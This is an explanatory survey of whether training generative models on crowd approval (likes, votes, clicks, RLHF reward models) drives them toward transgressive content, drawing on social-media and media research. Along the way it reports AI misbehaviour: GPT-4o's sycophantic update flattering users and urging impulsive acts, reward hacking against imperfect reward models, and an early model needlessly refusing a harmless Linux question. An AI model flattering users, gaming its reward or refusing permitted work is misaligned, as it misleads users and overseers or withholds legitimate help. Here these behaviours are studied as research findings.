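# Does optimizing for crowd approval push generative models toward transgressive content?

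## What crowd approval is and how it reaches a generative model

A generative model is a computer program that produces text, images, sound or video in response to a prompt. Crowd approval is the favourable reaction of large numbers of people to a model's output, or to the human-made material it learns from. Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that developers use it because nobody can write a formula for what people value in an answer, but people can tell a good answer from a bad one much more easily than they can write a good one. So developers collect likes, votes and choices, and use them to steer their models. The worry is that crowds often enjoy being shocked, and that a model optimized for their approval will become cruder, angrier or more extreme.

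That outcome is far from certain, because the same pressure has produced other results. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model fawn on users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) partly attributes this to a new training signal, users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which can favour agreeable answers.

Optimizing for approval can also make a model's output dull. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) summarizes evidence that annotators, the people who compare outputs for developers, lean toward conventional text even when both options are equally correct. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes the effect as a squeeze toward safe, familiar output. It cites work by Liu in which a model trained on preferences gave answers with the same meaning every time to 40 to 79% of the questions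 in one test. However, annotators are a different audience from the followers of a meme account, who may not share their taste for the familiar.

### Transgression, falsehood and flattery

Transgressive content breaks a norm that its audience recognizes. It can include insults (a reply that calls the user a moron), hostility to a group (a joke whose point is that immigrants steal), sexual explicitness (a nude picture on a children's page), gore (a close-up of a severed hand) or encouragement of harm (advice to drive home drunk). Because norms vary by audience, the same close-up of a severed hand would not be transgressive on a forum for horror-film make-up.

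False content isn't necessarily transgressive, since a wrong date for a battle offends nobody, and an insult can be accurate. Sycophancy, which means telling users what pleases them at the expense of accuracy or their interests, also differs from transgression. Praise for a hopeless business plan, for example, is dishonest but polite. The categories can overlap, because praising a dangerous plan both flatters the user and encourages harm. OpenAI reported that the GPT-4o update also fuelled users' anger and urged impulsive actions. Even so, an experiment showing that a crowd rewards flattery is not evidence that it rewards insults.

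Researchers often measure transgression with a toxicity score, a classifier's estimate of how abusive or hateful a text is. Classifiers often disagree, and a score designed to detect abuse can be low for the drunk-driving advice if the wording is friendly.

A model can gain approval by refusing fewer requests without becoming more transgressive, because some refusals are plain mistakes. Lambert reproduces a case in which an early chat model would not explain how to "kill" a Linux process, even though "kill" is the ordinary term for stopping one. People who vote for a model that answers this question are rewarding usefulness.

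### Signals of approval

An approval signal is any recorded reaction that somebody takes as a sign that people liked something. People give explicit signals to express a judgment, such as a like, a heart, an upvote, or a choice between two answers, as on the public voting site that *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes. Implicit signals are by-products of what people do anyway, such as clicking, sharing, buying or coming back the next day.

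Implicit signals are plentiful and easy to turn into training data. *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (2026) gives models pairs of headlines labeled "clicked more" and "clicked less". For video, it trains on 20,000 pairs of clips. Each pair contains two clips that one user saw on the same day, only one of which the user watched at length.

Clicks and viewing time are less clear signs of approval. They measure engagement, which also includes angry replies and time spent looking at something unpleasant. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* reports a randomized experiment in which Twitter's engagement-based ranking amplified hostile political content, yet users did not prefer the political tweets it selected for them. A system that treats engagement as approval can therefore attribute preferences to a crowd that its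 members would reject.

Preference data records which of two or more model outputs a person chose. Lambert stresses that the chosen output only has to be better than the alternatives shown, and may still be wrong. Similarly, if every option is offensive, the chosen one will be too.

Approval signals like these can reach a model's output by four routes. Developers can train on popular text, optimize a model for predicted approval, or choose among finished models by popularity. Users can also decide which of the model's outputs the public sees.

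### Training on popular text

The simplest method is to collect what the crowd liked and train the model to imitate it through *supervised fine-tuning*, which adjusts the model to assign higher probability to a chosen set of examples.

*LLUMI* (2026) describes a writing assistant for mental-health support that learned in this way from Reddit, a discussion site where users vote comments up or down. Its developers took up to three of the highest-scoring comments under each post, discarded any with a score (upvotes minus downvotes) below 2, and kept 42,503 examples. They also built 4,390 preference pairs, each matching a better-received comment with a worse-received one from the same thread. They trained the assistant on these pairs with *direct preference optimization*, a method that raises the probability of the preferred comment relative to the other.

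The project uses upvotes to identify supportive replies in mental-health communities, where that is a plausible assumption. But the selection rule doesn't check whether a reply is supportive, so if it were applied to a forum whose members upvote the cruellest put-downs, it would produce a training set of put-downs.

### Optimizing against a reward model

Votes are slow and expensive to collect, and training may require a judgment on every output. Developers therefore train a second model, called a reward model, to predict approval, and use its predictions to train the generative model or select among its outputs. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people compare outputs, the reward model learns to predict their choices, and the generative model then produces new outputs and learns to favor those with high predicted scores.

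Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that converts scores into odds of winning. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two outputs, then

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Suppose a crude joke scores 2 and a clean one scores 1. The difference is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the formula predicts that 73 voters in 100 will choose the crude joke. If the scores were equal, it would predict 50 in 100. As Lambert notes, only the difference matters, so adding ten points to both scores doesn't change the prediction. Training adjusts the scores to make the observed votes as probable as possible, with a penalty of −log P for each vote, where P is the predicted probability of that choice. Here the penalty is 0.31 for a vote for the crude joke and 1.31 for a vote for the clean one.

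If developers maximized the score alone, the generative model could drift into strange territory. They usually subtract a KL penalty, a cost that grows as the model's outputs move away from those of the model it started from:

maximize: average reward − β × KL(new model ‖ starting model).

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average, over the new model's outputs, of the logarithm of the ratio of each output's new probability to its starting probability. β sets how heavily the model is penalized for diverging from its starting point. According to Lambert, most implementations as of 2026 use some version of this penalty. He also derives the ideal solution, which multiplies each output's starting probability by e^(reward/β) and rescales the results to sum to one.

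An invented example shows how much the result depends on β. Suppose a model tells crude jokes 10% of the time, and the crowd's votes give crude jokes a one-point advantage. In the ideal solution, the model tells crude jokes 23% of the time when β is 1 and 86% of the time when β is 0.25. If the votes instead put crude jokes one point behind, their share falls to 4% when β is 1. The optimization magnifies whichever preference the votes contain, whether for or against shocking content.

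Selection can have the same effect without any training. In best-of-n sampling, a system generates n outputs and keeps the one with the highest predicted approval. Lambert distinguishes this from *rejection sampling*, in which developers then fine-tune the model on the selected outputs. In the joke example, if 10% of jokes are crude and the reward model scores every crude joke above every clean one, best-of-16 delivers a crude joke 81% of the time, which is the chance that at least one of sixteen attempts is crude. The KL divergence of best-of-n from the original model is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 1.8 for n = 16. That divergence is small, even though readers would quickly notice the increase in crude jokes.

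### Reward hacking

A reward model imitates people's judgments imperfectly. Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without improving what it was meant to measure. Lambert mentions long, confident answers that are unhelpful, and strings of rare words that happen to get high scores.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect under controlled conditions in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They had a large reward model stand in for the public and label 100,000 comparisons, then trained smaller reward models on those labels. When they optimized against the smaller models, the scores from those models kept climbing, while the large model's score rose at first and later fell. The KL penalty did little to help. It acted much like stopping the training early, though they caution that this may depend on their settings. They also point out that a tiny but well-aimed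 change can alter a model's behaviour a great deal while adding little KL, so a modest KL figure is weak evidence that the tone hasn't changed.

Collecting more votes improves results only slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the maximum gain in true reward grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the allowed KL divergence. By that rule, going from 300,000 comparisons to 3 million raises the maximum gain by about 9%. Past that maximum, further optimization mostly exploits the reward model's errors.

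Transgression is easily confused with reward hacking. If voters enjoy insults and the model learns to insult, the reward model has predicted approval correctly, and the problem is using approval as the goal. It is reward hacking if voters dislike insults but the reward model scores them highly as if they were wit. More accurate reward models would fix the reward hacking but could make the first problem worse.

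### Choosing among finished models

Developers also use approval to decide which models to release. They compare candidates on a leaderboard of votes or run an A/B test, giving different versions to randomly chosen groups of users and comparing their reactions. In effect, this is best-of-n applied to whole models instead of single answers. It can promote a trait that nobody trained for if the winning model happens to have it.

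*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports Meta's seven-day tests of successive versions of its social chat characters. Seven of the eight newly deployed models increased engagement, and the best of them raised a measure of engagement depth by 19.4%. Such tests can weigh heavily in launch decisions. Some expert testers felt that the behaviour of OpenAI's fawning GPT-4o update was slightly off, but users in the A/B test seemed to like it, and the company launched it.

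### Selection by people who use the model

The last route does not require a developer. Someone who runs a humour account may generate thirty images, post the two most startling, see which one spreads, and ask for more like it. The account's output can change a great deal over a few weeks while the model stays the same. Companies can do this on a larger scale, with software that writes the prompts and analyses the statistics. Some of the popular material ends up on the open web, where developers may gather it as training data for later models.

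### Three links in the chain

Crowd approval can push a model toward transgression only if the crowd rewards transgression, the training signal records that reward, and the model learns from it.

When a crowd prefers an offensive joke to a weak clean one, the offensive joke may have won because it was funnier. A better test of whether the crowd rewards transgression is to compare versions of similar quality that differ in how transgressive they are.

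Approval data may miss a real taste for edgy material, because people can be shy about showing it. Michigan Public's *X now hides your 'likes' from other users* (2024) quotes an engineering director at X, formerly Twitter, who argued that public likes discouraged people from liking "edgy" posts. X made likes private in June 2024. *When “Likers” Go Private* (Chuai, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) compared likes before and after the change and found no detectable rise for posts that were risky to endorse, although users in a survey experiment said they were somewhat more willing to like them. Shyness therefore probably distorts likes less than X supposed. The way approval is counted can also distort the signal. Adding up all approval lets one enthusiastic group give a post a high score, whereas a method called bridging scores content by whether people who usually disagree both approve of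 it.

What a model learns from crowd approval depends on how developers use the signal. In Meta's system, the main reward came from trained annotators because Nie and colleagues found users' reactions too noisy. They tried five user signals but used only two to help select training data: thumbs-up reactions and whether the user wrote again within ten minutes. No single character, however popular, could supply more than 3% of the conversations. Safety filters and refusal training can further block the crowd's influence. An offensive output is weak evidence that the model learned from the crowd, since it may have picked up the habit from its original training text. The test is whether the model produces offensive output more often than the version it started from. When people select outputs by hand, the model need not learn anything, because its users have learned what to ask for.

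## What audiences reward in the media and on social platforms

Crowds rewarded some writers and ignored others long before generative models existed, so there is plenty of human-made material for testing whether they favor transgression. Most of the evidence is indirect, because researchers have rarely measured transgression itself. They have measured things that often accompany it, such as negative words, anger, moral condemnation and hostility to political opponents, all of which can also appear in a decent article. They have also counted different reactions. A click shows that something caught a person's attention, and a share shows that the person wanted others to see it. Only a few researchers asked people whether they liked what they had seen.

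### Clicks on negative headlines

Upworthy, a website founded in 2012 that became famous for click-bait, tested headlines on its own readers. Editors commonly had to propose 25 headlines for a story and pick the most promising. The site then showed different ones to randomly chosen visitors. *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) analysed 12,448 of these tests, covering 53,699 headlines and about 2.8 million clicks. The tests come fairly close to the comparison needed for the first link, because the wording changes while the story stays the same.

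The researchers used a standard dictionary to count the positive and negative words in each headline. In a headline of average length, about 15 words, each extra negative word raised the click-through rate (the share of people shown a headline who click on it) by 2.3%, and each extra positive word lowered it by 1.0%. These changes are relative to an average rate of 1.39%, so one more negative word would add roughly three clicks per 10,000 displays of the headline. That is almost nothing for a single story, but a publisher with hundreds of millions of displays could profit from it. The pattern held even though Upworthy presented itself as a positive news outlet.

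Negative words are a poor measure of transgression. The most common in the sample were "wrong", "bad" and "awful", and a headline about an awful injustice doesn't break a norm. One test that Robertson and colleagues reproduce comes closer to measuring transgression. Upworthy tried four headlines on a story about cannabis, and the one with a swearword had the highest click-through rate, 0.94% against 0.58% for the lowest. But the four headlines shared hardly any words, so the swearword may have had nothing to do with it. The same doubt applies less strongly to the main result. Visitors were shown headlines at random, but editors chose which headlines contained negative words, and those headlines may have differed in other ways, such as being more specific.

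Words linked to anger had no clear effect on clicks, and words linked to fear reduced them slightly, although the researchers had predicted that both would attract clicks. Moral words also reduced clicks, and they weakened the advantage of negative words in the same headline. In an exploratory analysis, however, some blends of emotion, including outrage and disapproval, were associated with more clicks.

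All of this evidence concerns attention. People click before they read, so we can't tell from a click whether they approved of the story, and Robertson and colleagues make no claim about how readers felt. Upworthy's click-through rates also fell over time. Robertson and colleagues think its style may have worked best while it was new, which is a reason to doubt that any one provocative technique stays equally effective.

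### What people pass on

In 2008 the New York Times website listed the articles that readers had e-mailed most in the past 24 hours. Berger and Milkman (2011), in *What Makes Online Content Viral?*, used this list to study sharing. Their software visited the home page every 15 minutes for three months and captured 6,956 articles, a fifth of which made the list. They needed the other articles for comparison, because the list alone can't show whether people prefer to share angry articles or just come across a lot of them. Human raters scored 2,566 of the articles for the emotions they evoked.

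An article that evoked one standard deviation more anger than average was 34% more likely to make the list. For a typical article, that would raise the chance from about 20% to about 27%. Awe and practical usefulness each raised the chance by 30% and anxiety raised it by 21%, while sadness lowered it by 16%. Positive articles generally did better than negative ones. These figures account for an article's length, its author's fame and how long it was featured prominently on the home page.

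Berger and Milkman explain the pattern by arousal, or how strongly an emotion stirs people to act, which is high for anger and awe but low for sadness. To test this, they had 45 people read one of two versions of a story about an airline that damaged a band's guitars. In the angrier version, the baggage handlers didn't seem to care and the airline refused to pay. On a scale from 1 to 7, readers of that version rated their willingness to share the story at 5.71 on average, against 3.37 for readers of the milder one. An earlier check had found that the two versions differed in how much anger they evoked, but not in how interesting they were. The sample is small, though, and people who say they would share a story may not actually do so.

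One of the articles that scored highest for anger reported that Wall Street firms had paid large bonuses despite their losses. The bankers had broken a norm, and the newspaper reported it in ordinary newspaper prose. E-mailing such an article to a friend rewards an account of bad behaviour, which is different from rewarding an article that insults its readers or mocks a minority. Most research on anger and sharing does not separate the two. Disgust, which is closer to gore and obscenity, had no detectable link with sharing, but Berger and Milkman point out that New York Times articles seldom evoke it.

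### Moral and hostile language on Twitter

In *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks*, Brady, Wills and colleagues (2017) analyzed 563,312 tweets about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change. They counted words, such as "hate", that appear in both a dictionary of moral terms and a dictionary of emotional terms. Each additional moral-emotional word was associated with about 20% more retweets. Words that were only moral or only emotional were less strongly and less consistently associated with retweets.

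Whether harsh words spread further depended on the topic. On climate change, each negative moral-emotional word was linked to 31% more retweets. On same-sex marriage, where the mood at the time was mostly celebratory, negative words were linked to 13% fewer retweets and positive ones to 92% more. People seem to have shared whatever suited the mood of the conversation. On gun control and climate change, moral-emotional words were also linked to a larger increase in retweets among users who shared the tweet's author's politics than among those who didn't.

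The table shows the results for separate emotions alongside those from the two news sites. The percentages are not directly comparable because the first two columns give the change for a one-standard-deviation increase in an emotion, while the third gives changes in the retweet rate.

| Emotion | Clicks on Upworthy headlines | E-mailing of New York Times articles | Retweets of political tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
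| Anger | No clear effect | +34% | More on climate change, fewer on same-sex marriage |
| Fear or anxiety | −0.7% | +21% | Not reported |
| Sadness | +0.7% | −16% | −27% |
| Joy or positive tone | −0.9% | +13% | Varies by topic |

On the two news sites, sadness attracts clicks but discourages sharing, while fear does the opposite. Robertson and colleagues suggest that this is because clicking is private, while sharing is public and people use it to manage their reputation and show which group they belong to. That is plausible, but the difference may also come from the methods. The Upworthy analysis counted emotional words in headlines, whereas the New York Times raters judged how whole articles made them feel, and a calmly worded headline about bonuses can still make people furious. Either way, a model trained on clicks would learn something different from one trained on shares.

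Burton, Cruz and Hahn (2021) seriously challenged the Twitter result in *Reconsidering Evidence of Moral Contagion in Online Social Networks*. They reproduced the original figures from the original data, then applied the method to six other collections of tweets, on subjects ranging from COVID-19 to the Brexit referendum. Moral-emotional words were associated with more sharing in only two of the six. When the researchers added the original statistical controls to those two, the association disappeared for COVID-19 and remained only for tweets about the Mueller report on Russian interference in the 2016 American election.

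Burton and colleagues also tested a deliberately absurd theory, that tweets spread because they contain the letters X, Y and Z. The count of those letters predicted more sharing in four of the six collections, and in five of the six it predicted sharing better than the count of moral-emotional words did. The letters themselves are not a plausible cause, so tweets with many of them presumably differ from others in some way that does affect sharing, perhaps by being longer. Tweets with many moral-emotional words may differ similarly. They argue that purely correlational evidence of this kind is weak because researchers can choose among so many controls and ways of handling extreme values.

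Two members of the original team later returned to the question with new colleagues in *Estimating the effect size of moral contagion in online networks* (Brady, Rathje and colleagues, 2025). They fixed their analysis in advance, applied it to 849,266 tweets and found 15% more sharing per moral-emotional word. They also pooled 27 studies from five laboratories, with 4.8 million observations, and got an average of 12%. (FORRT's replication database gives this figure as 13% in its entry *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks*.) The association is therefore real on average, though smaller than it first looked. The pooled result does not fully answer the objection about causes, because any unmeasured difference between tweets with moral-emotional words and other tweets would turn up in replications too.

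The effect also varies a lot around the average. *The Impact of Blame Attribution on Moral Contagion in Controversial Events* describes the same dependence on topic on Chinese social media. Moral-emotional wording spread widely when a debate blamed individuals. On questions of governance the effect weakened or could reverse, and in a debate where people divided the blame, such wording could backfire.

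Hostility between political groups may attract more engagement than moral language. Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden (2021), in *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media*, analysed about 2.7 million Facebook and Twitter posts by American news outlets and members of Congress. Each word referring to the opposing side, such as the name of its party or one of its politicians, raised the odds that people would share the post by 67%, a much larger effect than that of negative or moral-emotional words. On Facebook, such words were also associated with angry reactions, while references to the poster's own side were associated with heart reactions.

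A reference to an opponent isn't necessarily an attack, so the 67% can't all be a reward for hostility. It is also hard to call the hostile posts transgressive. Supporters who applaud an insult to the other party may regard it as fair comment that breaks none of their own norms, even though it would offend half the country.

### Posts close to the line

Platforms have better data on this than outside researchers. In a November 2018 note on content moderation, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that engagement rises as a post gets closer to what the rules prohibit, wherever the company draws the line. His examples were revealing photographs that stop just short of nudity and offensive posts that just miss the company's definition of hate speech. He also reported that people engage more with such posts even when they later tell the company they don't like them.

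If that is right, stricter rules would not remove the incentive. If Facebook banned the most revealing tenth of the photographs it allowed, those just inside the new limit would then attract the extra engagement. Zuckerberg instead proposed showing a permitted post to fewer people the closer it came to the limit, so that publishers would lose reach by approaching it.

Zuckerberg's note is the most direct evidence about transgression in this literature, because it concerns distance from an explicit norm rather than the emotional tone of the words. But he published only a sketch of the rising curve, without the data behind it. Outsiders can't tell how steep the curve was or how Facebook measured a post's distance from the line. They also can't tell whether borderline posts drew engagement because they were borderline or because the pages that post them are good at attracting attention in other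 ways. By his own account, the curve describes engagement, not approval.

Facebook's treatment of emoji reactions shows what can happen when a platform overlooks that difference. In 2016 it gave users five alternatives to the like button, including a heart and an angry face. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (2021), a Washington Post investigation based on internal documents, reports that from 2017 Facebook's ranking formula counted each emoji reaction as five likes, on the theory that posts which provoke a stronger reaction keep people more involved. Under that rule, a post with 30 angry faces and no likes outscores a post with 100 likes, by 150 points to 100.

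An angry face may mean that the user hated the post, or that the user agreed with the post and hated what it described. The formula counted both in the post's favor. In 2019 Facebook's data scientists confirmed that posts which drew many angry faces were disproportionately likely to contain toxicity, misinformation and low-quality news. The company had already cut the weight of each emoji from five likes to four in 2018, and in September 2020 it cut the weight of the angry face to zero. According to the Washington Post, users then saw less misinformation and graphic violence, and their activity on the site did not fall. So at least some of the extra anger had neither served users nor helped the company keep them active.

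### Engagement compared with what users say they want

The randomized Twitter experiment mentioned earlier allows a more careful comparison of engagement with approval. In February 2023, researchers recruited 806 American users, some of whom took part more than once. Each time, the researchers collected the ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have put at the top of the user's feed and the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. They showed the user both sets in random order and asked about each tweet. They had preregistered their main hypotheses and analysis.

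Of the political tweets in the ranked feed, 62% expressed anger and 46% expressed animosity towards the author's political opponents. In the newest-first feed, the figures were 52% and 38%. These differences are sizeable, but just over half of political tweets expressed anger even without algorithmic ranking. The comparison may understate the ranking's influence, because authors who have learned what it favors write angrier tweets, which then appear in both feeds.

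For each tweet, the survey also asked users whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter. Across all topics, they rated the engagement-based selection slightly higher, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they rated its political tweets lower, by 0.18 standard deviations. They also reported feeling worse about their political opponents after reading the tweets the ranking picked.

The researchers then built a third feed for each user from the same twenty or so tweets, ranking first the ones the user had said yes to. This feed contained less anger and animosity than the engagement-based feed. But most of the drop in animosity came from removing attacks on the user's own side, while attacks on the other side largely stayed. People therefore still want some hostility even on reflection, though they may be more selective about its target.

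Another result suggests that users would not much miss the remaining divisive tweets. Users could answer only yes, no or indifferent, so many tweets tied. When the researchers broke the ties in favour of tweets without political animosity, the feed satisfied users' stated preferences just as well and contained far less divisive material. The researchers had only about twenty tweets per user to rearrange, half of which Twitter had chosen for engagement, and their volunteers were younger and more Democratic than the American population. A platform could draw on far more tweets, including civil ones that users never had a chance to pick in the experiment.

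A field experiment gives the clearest evidence that abuse holds attention. In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to hide toxic posts and comments from randomly selected users of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks. These users spent less time on the platforms and saw fewer advertisements than users with unfiltered feeds. What they posted also became less toxic.

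In a separate survey experiment, the same team found that toxic content arouses curiosity, and that engagement and well-being can diverge. Curiosity could help explain this divergence, since someone may open a thread to see how bad the insults are, read to the end and wish they hadn't. A company that judged its ranking by time spent would count that as a success, and would have a commercial reason to leave the insults up.

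### Whether likes teach people to express outrage

A crowd's reactions can also change what people produce. Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021) tested this on Twitter in *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*. They trained a classifier to recognize moral outrage and applied it to 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 users. Users tended to express more outrage after their outraged tweets earned more likes and retweets than usual. Psychologists call this reinforcement learning, in which an action becomes more frequent after a reward. Training a generative model on approval is based on the same idea.

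Observational data can mislead here as well, since a scandal might both make a user angrier and bring angry posts more likes. So the researchers ran two experiments, with 240 participants in all, on a simulated social network where they controlled the feedback. Participants who received more likes for outraged posts learned to choose such posts more often. They also picked up the style of the network around them. In the Twitter data, users in ideologically extreme networks, where outrage was already the norm, expressed more of it, and their behaviour depended less on the likes they got.

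Likes are closer to approval than clicks or viewing time, so this is some of the better evidence that crowds approve of outrage and that authors respond to that approval. But outrage, like anger, is often a defence of a norm. This research counts a tweet condemning a politician for taking bribes as outrage, though it would not be transgressive by most standards. The experiments show that people will post more of whatever a network rewards, but they don't establish how often networks reward insults or slurs.

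The visible count of reactions may itself affect how people respond to a post. PsyPost's *Virality on social media intensifies moral panics according to new study* describes eight studies. Some used real Twitter conversations, and others were experiments that varied the number of likes and retweets shown beside a tweet. The researchers asked participants how strongly each tweet made them feel that society was in danger and how likely they were to respond with anger. Across the studies, viral posts were more likely to draw moral outrage. Early popularity could therefore make later replies to the same post more outraged.

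### Where milder material does better

Audiences outside political social media often seem to prefer gentler content. In *Modeling Language Usage and Listener Engagement in Podcasts*, Reddy, Yu and colleagues (2021), who worked at Spotify, studied 5,371 podcast episodes on the service. For each episode, they calculated the share of first-time listeners who kept listening for at least five minutes. They compared the top and bottom quarters of episodes on this measure within each of four levels of podcast popularity.

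Swearing and negative language in general were associated with low engagement. The main exception was fearful language in the most popular group, which the researchers attribute to crime podcasts. They also reviewed the 537 episodes in the top tenth by engagement and found no harmful content, incendiary language or politically controversial topics. The subjects that held listeners included mental health, investing, parenting and crime. People can enjoy hearing about terrible acts without wanting the presenter to be abusive.

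Finding no harmful content in those 537 episodes doesn't show that podcasts are free of it. The collection contained only podcasts from publishers that Spotify owned or operated, which may have excluded the roughest material. If one episode in a thousand contained harmful content, even an unbiased sample of 537 would include only about 0.5 such episodes on average, so finding none would be unsurprising. The link with swearing is only a correlation, and podcasts with a lot of swearing may also ramble more or have worse sound. Five minutes of listening measures attention rather than popularity. The best-known podcasts kept a slightly smaller share of their new listeners, possibly because fame attracts people who soon find that the show isn't for them.

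Dissenter is a harder test of whether crowds prefer mild content, because its users seem especially likely to reward abuse. Gab, a social network popular with the far right, launched it in 2019 to let people comment on any web page without the page owner's consent. Rye, Blackburn and Beverly (2020), in *Reading In-Between the Lines*, collected 1.68 million comments on 588,000 links and scored them for toxicity. About a fifth of the comments scored 0.5 or more on a scale of severe toxicity from 0 to 1, roughly double the proportion in a comparison set from Reddit.

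Users could vote each link up or down, and comments were most toxic under links with a net score near zero. Toxicity fell as the score moved away from zero in either direction, and it was generally lower under upvoted links than under downvoted ones. Users were voting on the linked page rather than the comments, so this pattern doesn't show that they withheld approval from abuse. Someone might upvote a news report because they liked it and never read the comments. Rye and colleagues similarly suggest that users disagree with a downvoted page and then write angrily about it.

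The peak at zero is even less informative than it looks, because 415,000 of the 420,000 links with a net score of zero had received no votes at all. Very few were pages on which opinion was evenly split. Many of these links may also have had only a comment or two, in which case a single vicious remark could produce an extreme average. The voting data show that strong reactions to a page did not go with unusually vicious comments, but they give little evidence of whether Dissenter's users approved of the viciousness.

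Dissenter hid comments that it had labelled "offensive" unless a user chose to see them, and these were by far the most toxic on the site. Only 7% of active users had switched them on. This suggests that few users sought out such comments, but it doesn't prove that the other 93% disliked them, since most people never change a default setting.

Film audiences show their preferences through what they pay to see. *Does Hollywood Make Too Many R-Rated Movies?* (De Vany and Walls, 2002) compared the finances of about 2,000 films by their American age rating. Films rated R, which under-17s can see in cinemas only with an adult, usually contain strong violence, sex, drug use or language. The study compared whole distributions of results because a few huge hits dominate the averages. Milder films were generally more likely than R-rated ones to reach any given level of revenue or profit. Studios nevertheless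 made more R-rated films than films with any other rating.

Buying a ticket is a stronger sign of favour than a click, although people buy it before they have seen the film. The rating itself also reduces sales by turning away teenagers and families who might have enjoyed the film. The result is therefore more useful as evidence of how widely such films appeal, and it does not show that adults dislike violence or swearing on screen. A film needs millions of people to pay, and each normally buys one ticket however much they love it, so a scene that thrills some viewers and keeps others at home can easily lose money. A political post, by contrast, can do very well when a small group of devoted followers shares it repeatedly, while everyone it repels scrolls past.

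## How the way approval is counted can favour divisive content

Part of the difference between films and political posts comes from how approval is counted, because a count of likes ignores everyone who doesn't click. In a simple model with invented numbers, changing the counting method can change the winner even when the audience and its opinions stay the same.

### A threshold for liking

Give each viewer's reaction to an item a score, with zero for indifference, positive numbers for pleasure and negative numbers for dislike. Assume that the scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean μ and standard deviation s. The mean measures how much people like the item on average, and s measures how much they differ. A viewer clicks "like" only if the reaction is above a threshold t, so

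like rate = 1 − Φ((t − μ)/s),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, that lies below z.

For example, a plain joke might have μ = 0 and s = 1, while an edgy joke that breaks a norm has μ = −0.5 and s = 2. Viewers like the edgy joke less on average, but their opinions of it vary twice as much. If t is 2, viewers click like only when they are delighted. The plain joke then gets likes from 2.3% of viewers (1 − Φ(2)), and the edgy joke gets likes from 10.6% (1 − Φ(1.25)), more than four times as many.

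Suppose the site adds a dislike button, and people press it when their reaction is below −2. The plain joke gets dislikes from 2.3% of viewers and the edgy one from 22.7%. Subtracting dislikes from likes gives the plain joke a net score of 0 and the edgy one −12 points. The edgy joke gets as many likes as before, but its score now also reflects the people who disliked it.

A lower threshold also favours the plain joke. If people like anything that doesn't actively annoy them (say, t = −1), the plain joke leads by 84% to 60%.

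| Way of counting | Plain joke | Edgy joke | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes only, strict threshold (t = 2) | 2.3% | 10.6% | Edgy |
| Likes minus dislikes | 0 points | −12 points | Plain |
| Likes only, easy threshold (t = −1) | 84% | 60% | Plain |
| Vote between the two | 59% | 41% | Plain |

At t = 0.5, 31% of viewers like each joke. Above that threshold the edgy joke leads, and its relative advantage grows as t rises. At t = 3 it gets about thirty times as many likes. Some real signals are that rare. Users of a Meta chatbot, for example, gave heart reactions about 0.1% of the time. But a ratio as large as thirty depends on the exact shape of the bell curve far from its centre, and real reactions may not follow the curve that far out, so the model is more reliable for the direction of the effect than for its size.

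Counting only rare, enthusiastic approval favours content that divides opinion, and offensiveness is only one reason content might do so. A sentimental poem about a dying dog might make some readers cry and others cringe, and a strict threshold for approval would favour it just as it favours divisive offensive content. A model trained on rare likes could therefore become more tender instead of cruder.

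Some evidence suggests that negative material divides audiences. *When the Filter Bubble Bursts* (2016) examined likes and dislikes in several online communities, including Reddit and the image-sharing site Imgur, and treated an item as polarizing if it attracted many of both. Negative content predicted more polarization in three of the communities. This fits the model's assumption about edgy items, though much negative content breaks no norm.

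Another model of likes leads to the opposite conclusion about strict thresholds. Benkert and Schmutzler (2024), in *A Theory of Likes*, assume that good products are worth 1 to every buyer, bad ones are worth 0, and controversial ones are worth between 0 and 1, depending on the buyer's taste. If tastes are evenly spread and buyers give likes only to products worth at least 0.75 to them, a controversial product gets likes from 25% of buyers. Raising the standard to 0.9 reduces that to 10%. A good product gets a like from every buyer in both cases, so a very strict standard filters out the controversial products.

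The models differ because Benkert and Schmutzler assume that nobody values a controversial product more than a good one, whereas the edgy joke's fans enjoy it more than almost anyone enjoys the plain joke. When a strict threshold makes likes rare, their effect therefore depends on how good the clean jokes are. Likes will favour clean jokes if a generative model can write ones that delight nearly everyone, but if its clean jokes are merely acceptable, likes will favour the jokes that thrill a minority.

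### Votes between options

Preference data usually comes from choices between two outputs. If each voter's reactions to the two jokes are independent, the difference between them also follows a bell curve, and the chance that the edgy joke wins is

Φ((−0.5 − 0)/√(2² + 1²)) = Φ(−0.22), or about 41%.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the same formula to train reward models that estimate a mean and a spread for each output. In a two-way vote, spread can only pull the result towards 50%, so it can't make the joke with the lower mean win.

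This protection weakens when voters have more options. If a voter picks a favourite from the edgy joke and nine plain ones, the edgy joke wins about 17% of the time and each plain joke about 9%. Beating nine other jokes takes an unusually strong reaction, which the edgy joke produces more often than a plain one. Evidence from two-way votes may therefore not apply to a feed where people choose what to click from dozens of posts.

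Two-way votes don't record how strongly people feel. Suppose 60 readers in 100 find a joke about stammering slightly funnier than a clean one and rate it one point higher, while the other 40 find it hurtful and rate it five points lower. The stammering joke wins by 60 votes to 40, although its average rating is 1.4 points lower. The bell-curve model can't produce this result because its reactions are symmetrical, so it understates the risk of two-way votes.

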